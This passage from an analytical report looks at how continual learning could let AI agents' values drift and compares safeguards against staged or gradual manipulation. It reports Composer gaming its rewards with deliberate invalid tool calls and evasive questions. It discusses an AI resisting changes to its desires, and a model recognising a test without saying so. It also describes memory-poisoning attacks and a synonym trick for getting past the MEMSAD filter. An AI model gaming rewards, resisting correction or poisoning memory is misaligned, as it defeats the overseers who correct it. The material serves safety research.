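Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* by training a network on thousands of equally difficult tasks, each of which was to tell apart two kinds of picture, such as cats and houses. The network reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th it did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse. This happened at every training step size they tried. They kept the step size constant within each run, so they didn't test whether raising it after a surprise would help.

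The same problem appeared in a simulated ant that learned to walk by trial and error. When the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps, a standard algorithm did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. Even with constant friction, the ant improved for about 3 million steps before its performance collapsed.

Many units in the failing networks had become almost inactive, and in the ant's network the weights had also kept growing. Penalising large weights helped, as did continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a small share of the least-used units to random starting values.

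Language models lose plasticity too, although larger ones take longer. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation, using 5 billion tokens of each at a time. After each cycle, they measured how efficiently a copy of the model learned Vietnamese. The smallest models got worse at this after the first cycle, and one with 83 million parameters got worse after the seventh.

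The researchers fitted a formula to the point at which the decline began:

number of language blocks before decline = 0.000013 × (number of parameters)^0.83

Doubling a model's size therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a model with a billion parameters, the formula predicts a decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens. This extrapolates well beyond the sizes tested, but it fits an earlier finding that models of this size became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of pretraining.

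A shop with 2,000 tickets a day, each 500 tokens, would need almost 5,000 years to produce 1.8 trillion tokens. Its agent is more likely to have lost some plasticity before deployment, since three of the smaller models also declined when all eight languages were mixed throughout training, as in ordinary pretraining. The measured effects were small, however. They suggest that later retraining would be less efficient, not that it would fail.

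### When the world changes gradually

Slow learning can be an advantage if the world changes slowly. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (Chua, Precup and Richards, 2026) tested this on simulated agents. Some learned to walk or run while the mass of their bodies drifted up and down, and others moved through rooms whose floors became more or less slippery.

The agents learned successor features, which are predictions of what an agent will encounter if it takes a given action. Multiplying these predictions by a separate set of reward weights gives the action's expected value. To stabilise the predictions, Chua and colleagues linked several copies in a chain. The first copy learned directly from experience, and after each step neighbouring copies moved slightly towards each other. Each link was about four times slower than the one before it, so the last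 copies changed very little.

This design generally did best when the changes were large. Methods that favour stability, including elastic weight consolidation, beat two methods that restore plasticity: continual backpropagation and resetting the network's last layer. Chains of six or nine copies worked better than shorter ones. When the agents' mass changed only mildly, the chain added little.

The results may differ from Dohare and colleagues' partly because one change was abrupt and the other gradual, but the length of training may also matter. The walking agents trained for 2 million steps, whereas Dohare and colleagues' ant kept improving for about 3 million steps under constant friction before its performance collapsed. Chua and colleagues averaged over only five runs and judged adaptation by the agents' scores, without measuring plasticity directly. The method also requires plain gradient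 descent, because optimisers such as Adam would cancel the differences in speed between the copies.

These results suggest that a support agent whose customers change gradually may lose little from a low learning rate. They don't show what would happen after a sudden change, which is when surprise-driven plasticity is supposed to help.

### How far a model moves

Developers might hope to watch for value drift by measuring how much continual learning changes a model's internal representations, the numbers it computes from a text. Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, taught a version of Qwen3.8 to inflect words in seven languages, one after another, and compared three places to store the new knowledge:

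- **N-gram memory:** training changed only the model's built-in table of patterns of two or three tokens.
- **Shared LoRA:** one adapter kept learning through all seven languages.
- **Merged LoRA:** each language got a new adapter, which Wu then merged into the model's main weights.

After each round, Wu gave the model the same mathematics problems, which had nothing to do with the languages. Drift is the size of the change in the model's representations divided by their original size:

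| Round | N-gram memory | Shared LoRA | Merged LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 46% | 45% |
| 2 | 22% | 49% | 49% |
| 3 | 25% | 75% | 52% |
| 4 | 21% | 69% | 67% |
| 5 | 26% | 67% | 76% |
| 6 | 26% | 85% | 60% |
| 7 | 26% | 97% | 64% |

On programming problems, drift rose from 13% to 15% with the N-gram memory, from 25% to 39% with the shared adapter, and from 25% to 35% with merged adapters. The N-gram memory changed the model's representations in every round, but later changes largely undid earlier ones.

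With the N-gram memory, the model correctly inflected only 13 of 64 test words in Northern Sami immediately after learning it, compared with 31 or 32 with the adapters. By one measure, it also forgot earlier languages about as much as with the shared adapter, and almost twice as much as with merged adapters. All these figures come from one training run with the languages in one order.

### Why low drift doesn't prove stable values

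Drift on the mathematics problems was a poor measure of what the model was forgetting. Drift on each language's own test words correlated at 0.85 with how much of that language the model forgot, but the method with the least drift on mathematics did not have the least forgetting. Measurements of value drift could mislead in the same way, because an agent's representations of ordinary refund requests might hardly change while its representations of requests from unverified strangers changed a lot.

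The direction of drift also matters. Wu shows that when the output layer is frozen, drift changes the model's preference for one word over another only if it moves the representation along a particular direction. As an invented example, suppose an agent represents a ticket by two numbers, 10 and 0.2, and requires an identity check whenever the second is positive. If the first number falls to 5, the representation drifts by 50%, but the agent still checks. If the second falls to −0.2 instead, the representation drifts by only 4%, but the agent stops checking.

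Large drift can be harmless for the same reason. With merged adapters, the model's representations of mathematics problems moved by 64%, yet its score on them rose from 55% to 73%. The score rose largely because more of its answers were in a readable format.

An agent's behavior can also change when its weights don't, as it did with Zhao and colleagues' note-taking agents. So although representation drift is a useful warning sign, overseers still have to test what the agent does.

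### Updating desires too much or too little

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes directly discusses freezing values in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). He considers "brain-like AGI", a hypothetical kind of artificial general intelligence with two learning processes. One would update its beliefs from what it observes, and the other would update its desires from a reward signal. For example, a person learns a fact when they hear the name of a country's capital, and gains a desire when they try a new activity and enjoy it.

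If the second process never stops, the system's desires fit the reward more and more closely, including its flaws, which Byrnes calls over-sculpting. For example, a system rewarded for human approval might learn to force people to approve.

Byrnes thinks it is too crude to prevent value drift by setting the learning rate for desires to zero at some point while the system goes on learning facts, partly because a bad desire may form first. People react when they catch someone misleading them, so a system might learn to avoid getting caught before it learned to be honest, and freezing its desires too early would keep it that way.

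Updating desires too little, or under-sculpting, has two further dangers. The lesser is path dependence, where the final desires depend on what the system happened to learn before the updates stopped. The greater is that its desires rest on vague concepts that may not fit new situations. A support agent might have learned to protect customers when every customer was a person. If customers later sent AI assistants to act for them, the agent would have to decide whether obeying the assistant protects the customer. According to Byrnes, people settle such cases by repeatedly consulting their own moral reactions, which a system with frozen desires might be unable to do.

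In the discussion of the essay, one reader objects that language models such as Claude can already reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar moral cases. Byrnes answers this kind of objection by arguing that the internet is full of science fiction, so cases that seem strange to us may be familiar to a model. Neither side offers a test that would settle the matter.

Byrnes's account of compassion suggests a middle course. He proposes that people have an innate detector that responds to faces, voices and other signs that someone is present. When it responds, the brain updates its model of what is good or bad for others. When nobody is there, the learning rate for that model falls to zero, but the model still influences decisions. This would explain why most people don't gradually learn to cheat absent friends, even when they could get away with it.

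Such learning depends on reliable evidence, which is different from surprise. An agent that learned more when surprised might update its values most in unfamiliar situations, where its feedback could be least reliable.

The reader also points out that many people throughout history lived with slaves and felt no compassion for them, which suggests that culture shapes much of morality. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes himself considers another way human-like drives could fail, which is that a system's desires about outcomes might, over time, crowd out its desires to be honest and helpful.

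### Who can still correct the agent

If developers freeze an agent's values at release, they also freeze any mistakes that their tests missed. The shop's managers may later decide that the agent is too hard on stranded travellers, or find that it treats some customers unfairly. If nobody could retrain the agent, it would keep behaving this way until the managers replaced it.

An agent might resist correction of its own accord. Byrnes argues that a capable system with goals for the distant future would usually try to prevent changes to its desires, because they would make it less likely to achieve those goals. He compares this to a man leading a campaign against nuclear war who turns down a drug that would make him content with the world as it is. A system could avoid experiences that might change it, much as people avoid cigarettes for fear of addiction, or it could alter its own learning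 rate. Resisting change would help if the system's desires were good and do harm if they were bad. Byrnes calls this resistance a very strong default but not inevitable, since people often welcome changes in their own desires.

In practice, freezing can mean that the agent stops learning on the job but its developers can still retrain it. This avoids most of the problem, and developers already do it with most language models. The main drawback is delay, because the agent stays wrong until developers notice and correct it. An agent that learns quickly on the job may recover sooner from both mistakes and manipulation.

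General measures of plasticity don't capture this distinction. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) proves that, under its definitions, an agent's plasticity equals its environment's power to influence it. The support agent's environment includes both fraudsters and the shop's managers, so reducing its plasticity uniformly makes it harder for both groups to change the agent.

### Can beliefs and values be separated in a language model?

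Values can be frozen while beliefs keep changing only if the two are stored or updated separately. Chua and colleagues' agents have some of this separation, because their predictions and reward weights are different sets of numbers. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to keep beliefs and desires separate, but he notes that John Wentworth expects a single learned structure that contains both.

Standard language models have no separate process for updating values. The same training changes the same weights whether a text states a fact or shows a preference. Wu recommends writing new knowledge only into the N-gram memory. But that memory could store a bad habit as easily as a fact, and it feeds into nearly all of the model's later layers.

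Some experiments suggest that a model's beliefs about itself can change without a similar change in how often it refuses harmful requests. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) trained small models to believe, for example, that they were worthless or worthy. In most comparisons, the "worthless" models were 12 to 15 percentage points less likely to state a need of their own. But all the models refused 94% to 100% of harmful requests.

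This shows that training can change a model's beliefs about itself, and some of its behaviour, without weakening its refusals. It doesn't show that beliefs and values are separate in general. The beliefs had little to do with harming others, so there was no strong reason to expect them to affect refusals. Models with positive and negative beliefs did differ in other behaviour, such as confidence and giving up on hard problems. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, training on narrow and sometimes harmless answers changed models' behaviour much more widely.

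Even perfect separation would protect the support agent only in part, since a fraudster could still change its beliefs about who is honest.

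## Which safeguards fit the risk, and what does each miss?

Most safeguards that would stop a sudden attack on a learning agent would miss a slow one. An agent that changes slowly may hardly differ from yesterday's version, so overseers have to compare it with a fixed version they approved. To deal with sudden change, they can hold back lessons from surprising events until someone has checked them. Researchers have tested some safeguards on agents built like today's products and others only on simpler systems. No one seems to have published a test of any of them on a surprise-driven learner under manufactured change, manufactured volatility and gradual shift, so we mostly have to infer how well they would work there.

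### Limits on how far an agent can move

Suppose no single interaction can change the support agent's trust in urgent, unverified requests by more than 0.01. Raising trust from 0 to 0.8 then takes at least 80 interactions, whether the requests are honest or staged. If the agent learns from batches of ten requests, each batch can change its trust by at most 0.1, so the fraudster needs eight batches instead of three.

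The cap also limits how far manufactured volatility can move trust in each batch, however high the learning rate gets. But it wouldn't slow the attack in the running example, where a rate of 0.5 and an error of 0.2 move trust by exactly 0.1 per batch. The cap also slows recovery. After an attack that leaves trust at 0.8, the capped agent needs two fraudulent batches, rather than one, to start checking identities again.

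A cap on each step doesn't stop a gradual shift, because it doesn't limit the total change. The fraudster moved trust by only 0.02 per batch, well below the cap of 0.1, so he still needs just 40 batches, or 400 requests. A shop with 2,000 urgent requests a day gets through that many in about five hours, while one with 20 a day takes 20 days. A cap of 0.01 per day would be harder to get around, but the agent would then need 80 days to make the same adjustment to a real change.

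A cap on the agent's total distance from an approved checkpoint deals with all three attacks. If overseers approve the agent at a trust of 0 and it can move at most 0.3 from there, the fraudster can't push it past 0.6, where it stops checking. When the world really changes by more than the cap allows, the agent has to wait for its overseers to approve a new checkpoint. The fraudster could exploit these approvals too. If the overseers approve the agent at 0.3 and again at 0.6, each change looks modest, but the next update lets him through. Overseers should therefore compare each candidate with the original version as well as the last approved one.

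Distance is much harder to measure in a language model than in an agent with one number. A model's representations can move a long way without affecting a decision, or move slightly and reverse it. A tight limit can also hinder learning. In *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, Si and Qin (2026) trained small networks on one task after another and found that tying them to their old representations reduced drift but made later tasks harder to learn. Elastic weight consolidation is more selective, but it protects only what its developers measured.

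*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* expresses the hope that companies won't publicly release agents with unlimited updates, but predicts that others will eventually release open-source versions, which could pressure companies to follow. Some of the hardest work, such as original research in mathematics, may need agents that can change a lot.

### Surprise as a reason to check

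An agent can respond to a surprising event by looking for more evidence before it learns anything. Change-point theory supports this. If staged changes are as common as real ones and look the same, even a Bayes factor surprise of 1,000 leaves the probability of a real change at 0.48. Suppose the agent then runs a check that succeeds nine times in ten after a real change and one time in ten otherwise. If the check succeeds, the probability rises to 0.89.

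The check has to use information that the fraudster doesn't control. For example, the shop could call customers on the phone number it already has, or wait a few weeks to see whether anyone reports a stolen account. Asking the same customers for more details would only give the fraudster another chance to lie.

A gradual shift stays below the alarm threshold, and lowering the threshold causes more false alarms. If 30% of requests are honest and the agent's estimate is correct, about 8% of batches of ten will still differ from that estimate by more than 0.2. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would make the fraudster's gradual shift take 80 batches instead of 40, but about 30% of ordinary batches would trigger the alarm. Manufactured volatility makes this worse because a run of erratic batches can trigger so many alarms that reviewers start approving everything.

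The measure of surprise also matters. A perplexity filter detects odd wording, but a manipulator can write ordinary sentences. That may be why such a filter missed every successful attack in Feng and colleagues' experiments.

### Whose evidence it is

The Kalman filter gives less weight to noisy observations, and the same principle applies to unreliable or connected sources. Suppose the agent's uncertainty M is 10 and each report has a noise r of 100. One report justifies a learning rate of 10 / 110, or 0.09. Averaging ten independent reports reduces the noise to 10, which justifies a rate of 0.50. But if one fraudster controls all ten accounts, the reports carry little more information than one, and the rate should stay near 0.09. An agent that treats them as independent will learn more than five times too fast.

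This protects against all three attacks if the agent can tell which accounts belong together. A fraudster will try to hide the connection, so the shop might look for shared addresses, devices or payment cards.

Track records are easier to collect but also easier to fake. *SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes a system that gives a trust score to every AI agent that writes to a shared memory. The score starts at 0.667, rises with good behaviour and falls with bad, and the system blocks agents with scores below 0.3 from writing. In simulations of 200 operations per agent, honest agents ended at about 0.95 and an agent that wrote false notes from the start ended at 0.05.

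Bhardwaj also simulated an agent that behaved well for 100 operations and then began to write contradictory notes. Its trust score fell from 0.902 to 0.249, just below the 0.3 threshold for blocking it. If the bad signals built up evenly, the agent would have written about three-quarters of its contradictory notes before its score crossed that threshold. The fraudster in the running example also begins with honest requests, so a track record would make the agent trust him more when he asks for the account he wants.

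### Keeping the old lesson

An agent can store a possible change as a new context and keep what it already knows. The ideal learner of Liakoni and colleagues and the larger version of SpikeSuM both do this. If someone manufactured the change, the support agent could then return to its old caution at the first sign of fraud, but it might already have handed over an account.

This safeguard is weakest against a gradual shift. If each step looks normal, the agent revises its old context instead of opening a new one, much as the rats in Gershman and colleagues' gradual group seem to have done. Manufactured volatility could also use up the contexts the agent has room for.

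An agent that suspects a change can also revert to a trusted prior, the dispositions its developers tested. A staged change then pushes it towards its approved behaviour. The fraudster might still benefit if the agent had recently learned to recognise one of his tricks, because the reset would erase that lesson.

Fallback after a surprise does nothing about a gradual shift, but a constant pull towards the prior can limit one. Suppose the agent also moves 5% of the way back to its approved trust of 0 after every batch. A gradual shift that stays 0.2 ahead of the agent now stalls at 0.38, where the pull cancels the fraudster's progress. The pull also weakens what the agent learns from honest requests. If 90% of requests really became honest, an agent with a steady learning rate of 0.1 would settle at 0.59 and keep checking everyone. A surprise-driven agent would stay above 0.6, but it would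 also stay there if the honest requests were staged.

### Holding new lessons back

Overseers can also keep what an agent learns separate until they have tested it, then either make it permanent or roll it back. An agent with a text memory could write new notes to a separate file, and one that learns in its weights could store the changes in an adapter. Before merging an adapter, developers could undo its largest weight changes. In offline experiments by Sun and colleagues, this greatly reduced the spread of surprising facts.

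The best-documented example in a commercial product comes from Cursor, a company that makes a coding assistant. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how it retrains its model Composer on the reactions of real users. Each cycle has four steps:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from conversations with the present version.
2. It turns users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights.
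3. It runs the new version through a set of tests to look for significant regressions.
4. If the results are good, it releases the new version.

A cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison of Composer 1.5 versions, users kept 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies after the training. One strange conversation probably has little effect because a cycle uses so much data, but Jackson and colleagues did not test this, or what would happen if a group of users staged their reactions.

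Composer also learned to cheat in two ways. Cursor was discarding examples with invalid tool requests, so Composer began making invalid requests on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, which let it avoid the penalty. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the second problem through monitoring and changed the rewards. Without that change, the share of conversations with edits would have fallen sharply.

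A test that compares each version only with the previous one could easily miss this kind of decline. If edits fell by 1% with every release, they would fall by 28% over the 33 releases that fit into a week. Quarantine therefore needs a fixed reference to catch a gradual shift. It works well against a manufactured change if the tests cover the affected behaviour, or if the staged requests stop before the review and the next batch of evidence contradicts them. It also delays every lesson from genuine evidence by the length of the review.

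To roll an agent back, overseers must know which version was still good. This is harder to determine after a gradual shift over 40 batches than after a manufactured change with an obvious date. Returning to the version before the shift began would also erase everything the agent rightly learned in the meantime. Bhardwaj's system allows more selective repairs by recording who wrote each memory, by what route, the trust level assigned to the writer at the time, and every later change. Such records would help with the copied instructions that Yang and colleagues found in agents' later notes, if the agent also records which old notes each new one draws on.

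### Filtering what goes into memory

Gowda (2026), in *MEMSAD*, tests a filter that examines notes before an agent stores them. It relies on the fact that a false note does harm only if the agent retrieves it, which means that the note must resemble the questions the attacker wants to influence. MEMSAD turns the note and recent user questions into lists of numbers and measures how similar they are. It compares the note's score, an equal mix of its highest and average similarity to those questions, with the scores of known harmless notes:

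reject the note if its score > average harmless score + 2 × standard deviation of harmless scores

Gowda proves that when the score depends only on the highest similarity, any small continuous change to the note's numbers that makes the note harder to detect also makes the agent less likely to retrieve it.

The tests used a simulated memory of 1,000 harmless notes and three published attacks. MEMSAD detected 40% of the false notes from MINJA, in which the attacker only sends the agent questions, and 20% from InjecMEM, which needs a single interaction. It detected none from AgentPoison, which attaches a trigger phrase to questions, until Gowda calibrated it on questions containing the trigger, after which it detected them all. It rejected no harmless notes in any of these tests.

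A combination of three other defences caught every attack without a false alarm. One of them, a hidden watermark in every legitimate note, also caught every attack on its own. But the watermark fails without warning if the agent automatically saves notes by a route that bypasses the check.

An attacker who knows how MEMSAD works can fool the filter 80% to 100% of the time by replacing about four or five words in each note with synonyms, and the notes remain just as easy to retrieve. The mathematical guarantee doesn't cover these replacements, because changing a word isn't a small continuous change. An extended version that also checks spelling patterns detected 40% of the InjecMEM notes that used synonyms, up from none.

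MEMSAD also loses its guarantee if a colluding user shapes the history of questions. The filter is a learner and faces the same trade-off as the agent it protects. It uses recent questions to define what is normal, and Gowda shows that the best number to use is proportional to (noise / drift)^(2/3). If users' questions begin to drift eight times as fast, the filter should use a quarter as many. A fraudster who made the questions look erratic, or changed them slowly, might therefore weaken the filter before attacking the agent.

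### Repairing a memory after an attack

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, propose a method called DREAM for repairing a memory that already contains false notes. It draws on research suggesting that a weak reminder can make a human memory fragile, so that it fades unless something reinforces it. DREAM gives every note a weight between 0 and 1, and the agent retrieves notes with low weights less often. While the agent isn't working, DREAM repeats these steps:

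1. It adds a little random noise to the list of numbers that represents each note.
2. It scores how well the note withstands the noise, based on how close it stays to its original position and how clearly it still differs from the average note.
3. It marks notes that score far below average as suspicious.
4. It raises the weights of stable notes that have proved useful and lowers the others.

The lowering follows this rule:

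new weight = old weight × e^(−λ), where λ = λ₀ × (1 + k × suspicion) × (1 − usefulness)

With λ₀ at 0.4 and k at 10, a note with a suspicion of 0.5 and no record of usefulness loses 91% of its weight in one round. With a usefulness of 0.9, it loses only 21%. A false note could therefore survive longer if the attacker first made it seem useful.

Liu and colleagues tested DREAM on agents that answer questions about medical records or general knowledge. The table shows how often two attacks succeeded with GPT-5.4-mini as the underlying model:

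| Attack and task | No defence | Perplexity filter | AI auditor | DREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison, medical records (eICU) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2.14% |
| AgentPoison, general knowledge (StrategyQA) | 60% | 39.5% | 21.5% | 0% |
| MINJA, medical records (eICU) | 90.71% | 70.34% | 72.70% | 1.60% |
| MINJA, general knowledge (StrategyQA) | 90.80% | 59.34% | 0% | 12% |

DREAM also improved the agents' accuracy on ordinary questions, from 71% to 85% in the first test. But in the last test, a language model that only audited the memories did better than DREAM. The perplexity filter's results are further evidence that unusual wording is a poor sign of an attack.

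DREAM assumes that only a small share of the notes are false, because it judges each one against the average. It still had the lowest attack success rate when Liu and colleagues planted 64 false notes, but a fraudster who supplied most of an agent's memories could change the average. DREAM would probably also miss a gradual shift made up of genuine experiences, since each note might look normal.

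### Training the approved values back in

Character training teaches a model a stable set of values and ways of behaving. According to *A list of research directions in character training*, the first open-source method has two stages. A stronger model uses a written list of principles to show the model how to answer, and the model learns to prefer such answers. The model then trains on its own reflections about the principles and on conversations in which two copies of it discuss them.

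*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests giving a learning agent a little character training every day before it returns to work, in a cycle like Cursor's. This is only a proposal, since Jackson and colleagues trained Composer on users' reactions and did not test character training. The daily training would keep pulling the agent towards the approved values, so it could counter a gradual shift if the pull were strong enough. Ding and colleagues found that a short reminder within a session largely restored the tested models' usual style, but style is much easier to restore than values.

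How often an agent would need such training depends on how quickly the effects wear off. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) compares the loss of safety during harmless fine-tuning to catastrophic forgetting, and uses continual-learning methods to prevent it. But *Safety Training Persists Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) found that the effects of safety training survived later training for helpfulness. Plaut's agents used tools over several steps, which makes the result more relevant to a support agent, but they were trained offline. All versions of the agents fell close to a straight-line trade-off between safety and helpfulness, so stronger anchoring may make an agent less useful.

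Adding good examples can also backfire. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed the small model Qwen3-8B to speak German and had it produce 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German words, and a fresh copy of the model never answered in German after training on them. The researchers then added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users. A model trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

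They found the same pattern with bad behaviour when they trained the model on examples of gaming a success measure, each with an inoculation prompt that asked for this behaviour. Under that prompt, 6.7% of the model's answers to other questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When only 20% of the examples showed gaming and the rest were the model's own harmless answers, the figure rose to 15.7%. Under an ordinary prompt it was 4.5%, so a standard test would have missed the change.

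Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean examples tell the model what to associate the trait with. In the bad data, the task and the trigger (the name Michael or the inoculation prompt) always occur together, so the model tends to link the trait to the task. Clean examples of the same task without the trait rule that out and leave the trigger. Their simple statistical model predicts what share of the trait appears when the trigger is present:

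share = 1 / (1 + c / bad examples + c / (a + q × clean examples))

The variable q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the bad ones, from 0 to 1. The other two variables measure how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task (a) and to the trigger (c). With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 for a and 1,500 for c, 5,000 bad examples alone give a share of 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises the share to 76%.

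These were small models trained offline, and nobody has tested the effect on an agent that learns at work. But if developers mixed approved tickets into a support agent's training, and a certain booking code appeared in all the fraudster's requests but in none of those tickets, the agent might learn to skip identity checks only for that code. General instruction data had a weaker effect than closely matched examples, and sometimes none, so conversations about principles may be safer to add than near-copies of the agent's tickets. Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing features that reveal where data came from, but they have not tested this. Screening training examples one at a time can't rule out harm that appears only when the model learns from them together.

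### Watching for drift

A readable memory lets overseers filter what the agent has kept, as well as what it has seen. Each new note may seem reasonable by itself, so to notice a gradual shift they have to compare the whole memory with an approved copy. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* warns that keeping all of an agent's lessons in ordinary text files would also make it easier for the agent to copy them into new agents.

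Fixed tests measure behaviour directly, whatever form the agent's memory takes. Overseers could give the agent the same set of unverified requests every week and count how often it skips the identity check. The set has to be large. If the agent has begun to skip 2% of checks, a test of ten requests will show no skipped checks 82% of the time. With 200 requests, that falls to 2%.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a safety evaluation tests a fixed snapshot, so its results hold only until the next update. If an agent learned after every ticket, the results would be outdated at once, and overseers would have to rely on frequent samples. An agent with months of memories is also hard to test before release, because developers would need to invent a realistic history for it. Testing copies of the deployed agent avoids this problem but costs more.

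An agent may also behave differently when it recognises a test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The paper's method trains one copy of a model to describe the model's internal activity in words and another to reconstruct that activity from the description. A learning agent might also adapt to repeated tests, as Chan warns, so overseers could keep some tickets the same for comparison and replace the others.

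The same kind of method can help monitor an agent while it works. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that monitors which read a model's internal activity are becoming more important because models' written reasoning may reveal less than it used to. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic already uses such monitors in production, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

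These monitors might detect that protecting customers has become a lower priority for an agent before it gives away an account. But they could become less accurate as the agent learns, because a monitor calibrated on the original model might give wrong results once the agent's representations have drifted as far as those in Wu's experiment. Recalibrating the monitor on the changed agent could make it classify the drift as normal. An agent that keeps its weights fixed and learns through text notes would largely avoid this problem.

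### How the safeguards compare

In the table, "deployed-style" means someone has tested the safeguard on a product or on an agent with tools or memory. "Elsewhere" covers simulations, small networks, animals and offline training.

| Safeguard | Manufactured change | Manufactured volatility | Gradual shift | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on each update | Slows it | Limits its speed | Has no effect if the steps are small | Only proposed |
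| Cap on total distance | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits it until overseers approve a new checkpoint | Elsewhere |
| Checks triggered by surprise | Work if the evidence is independent | Can overwhelm reviewers | Miss it | Deployed-style, for perplexity filters, with mostly poor results |
| Weighting by source | Works if linked accounts are visible | Works if linked accounts are visible | Helps, but a patient attacker can earn trust | Elsewhere |
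| Separate contexts | Preserve the old lesson | May run out | Miss it | Elsewhere |
| Fallback on a trusted prior | Pulls the agent back | May erase good lessons | Works only with a constant pull | Elsewhere |
| Quarantine and rollback | Work if the tests cover the behaviour | Average out some of the swings | Need a fixed reference | Deployed-style, in Composer |
| Memory filter (MEMSAD) | Catches some false notes | May lose its calibration | Probably misses genuine experiences | Elsewhere |
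| Memory repair (DREAM) | Works if few notes are false | Unclear | Probably misses genuine experiences | Deployed-style |
| Repeated character training | May restore values, but could leave a hidden trigger | May restore values between attacks | Works if the pull is strong enough | Only proposed |
| Readable memory | Shows the new lesson | Shows contradictory notes | Needs comparison with an approved copy | Deployed-style, for AI auditors, with mixed results |
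| Repeated fixed tests | Catch it after the next test | May fall between swings | Catch it if the tests include the right cues | Deployed-style |
| Activation monitors | May catch it | May catch it | May drift along with the agent | Deployed-style, but not on agents whose weights keep changing |
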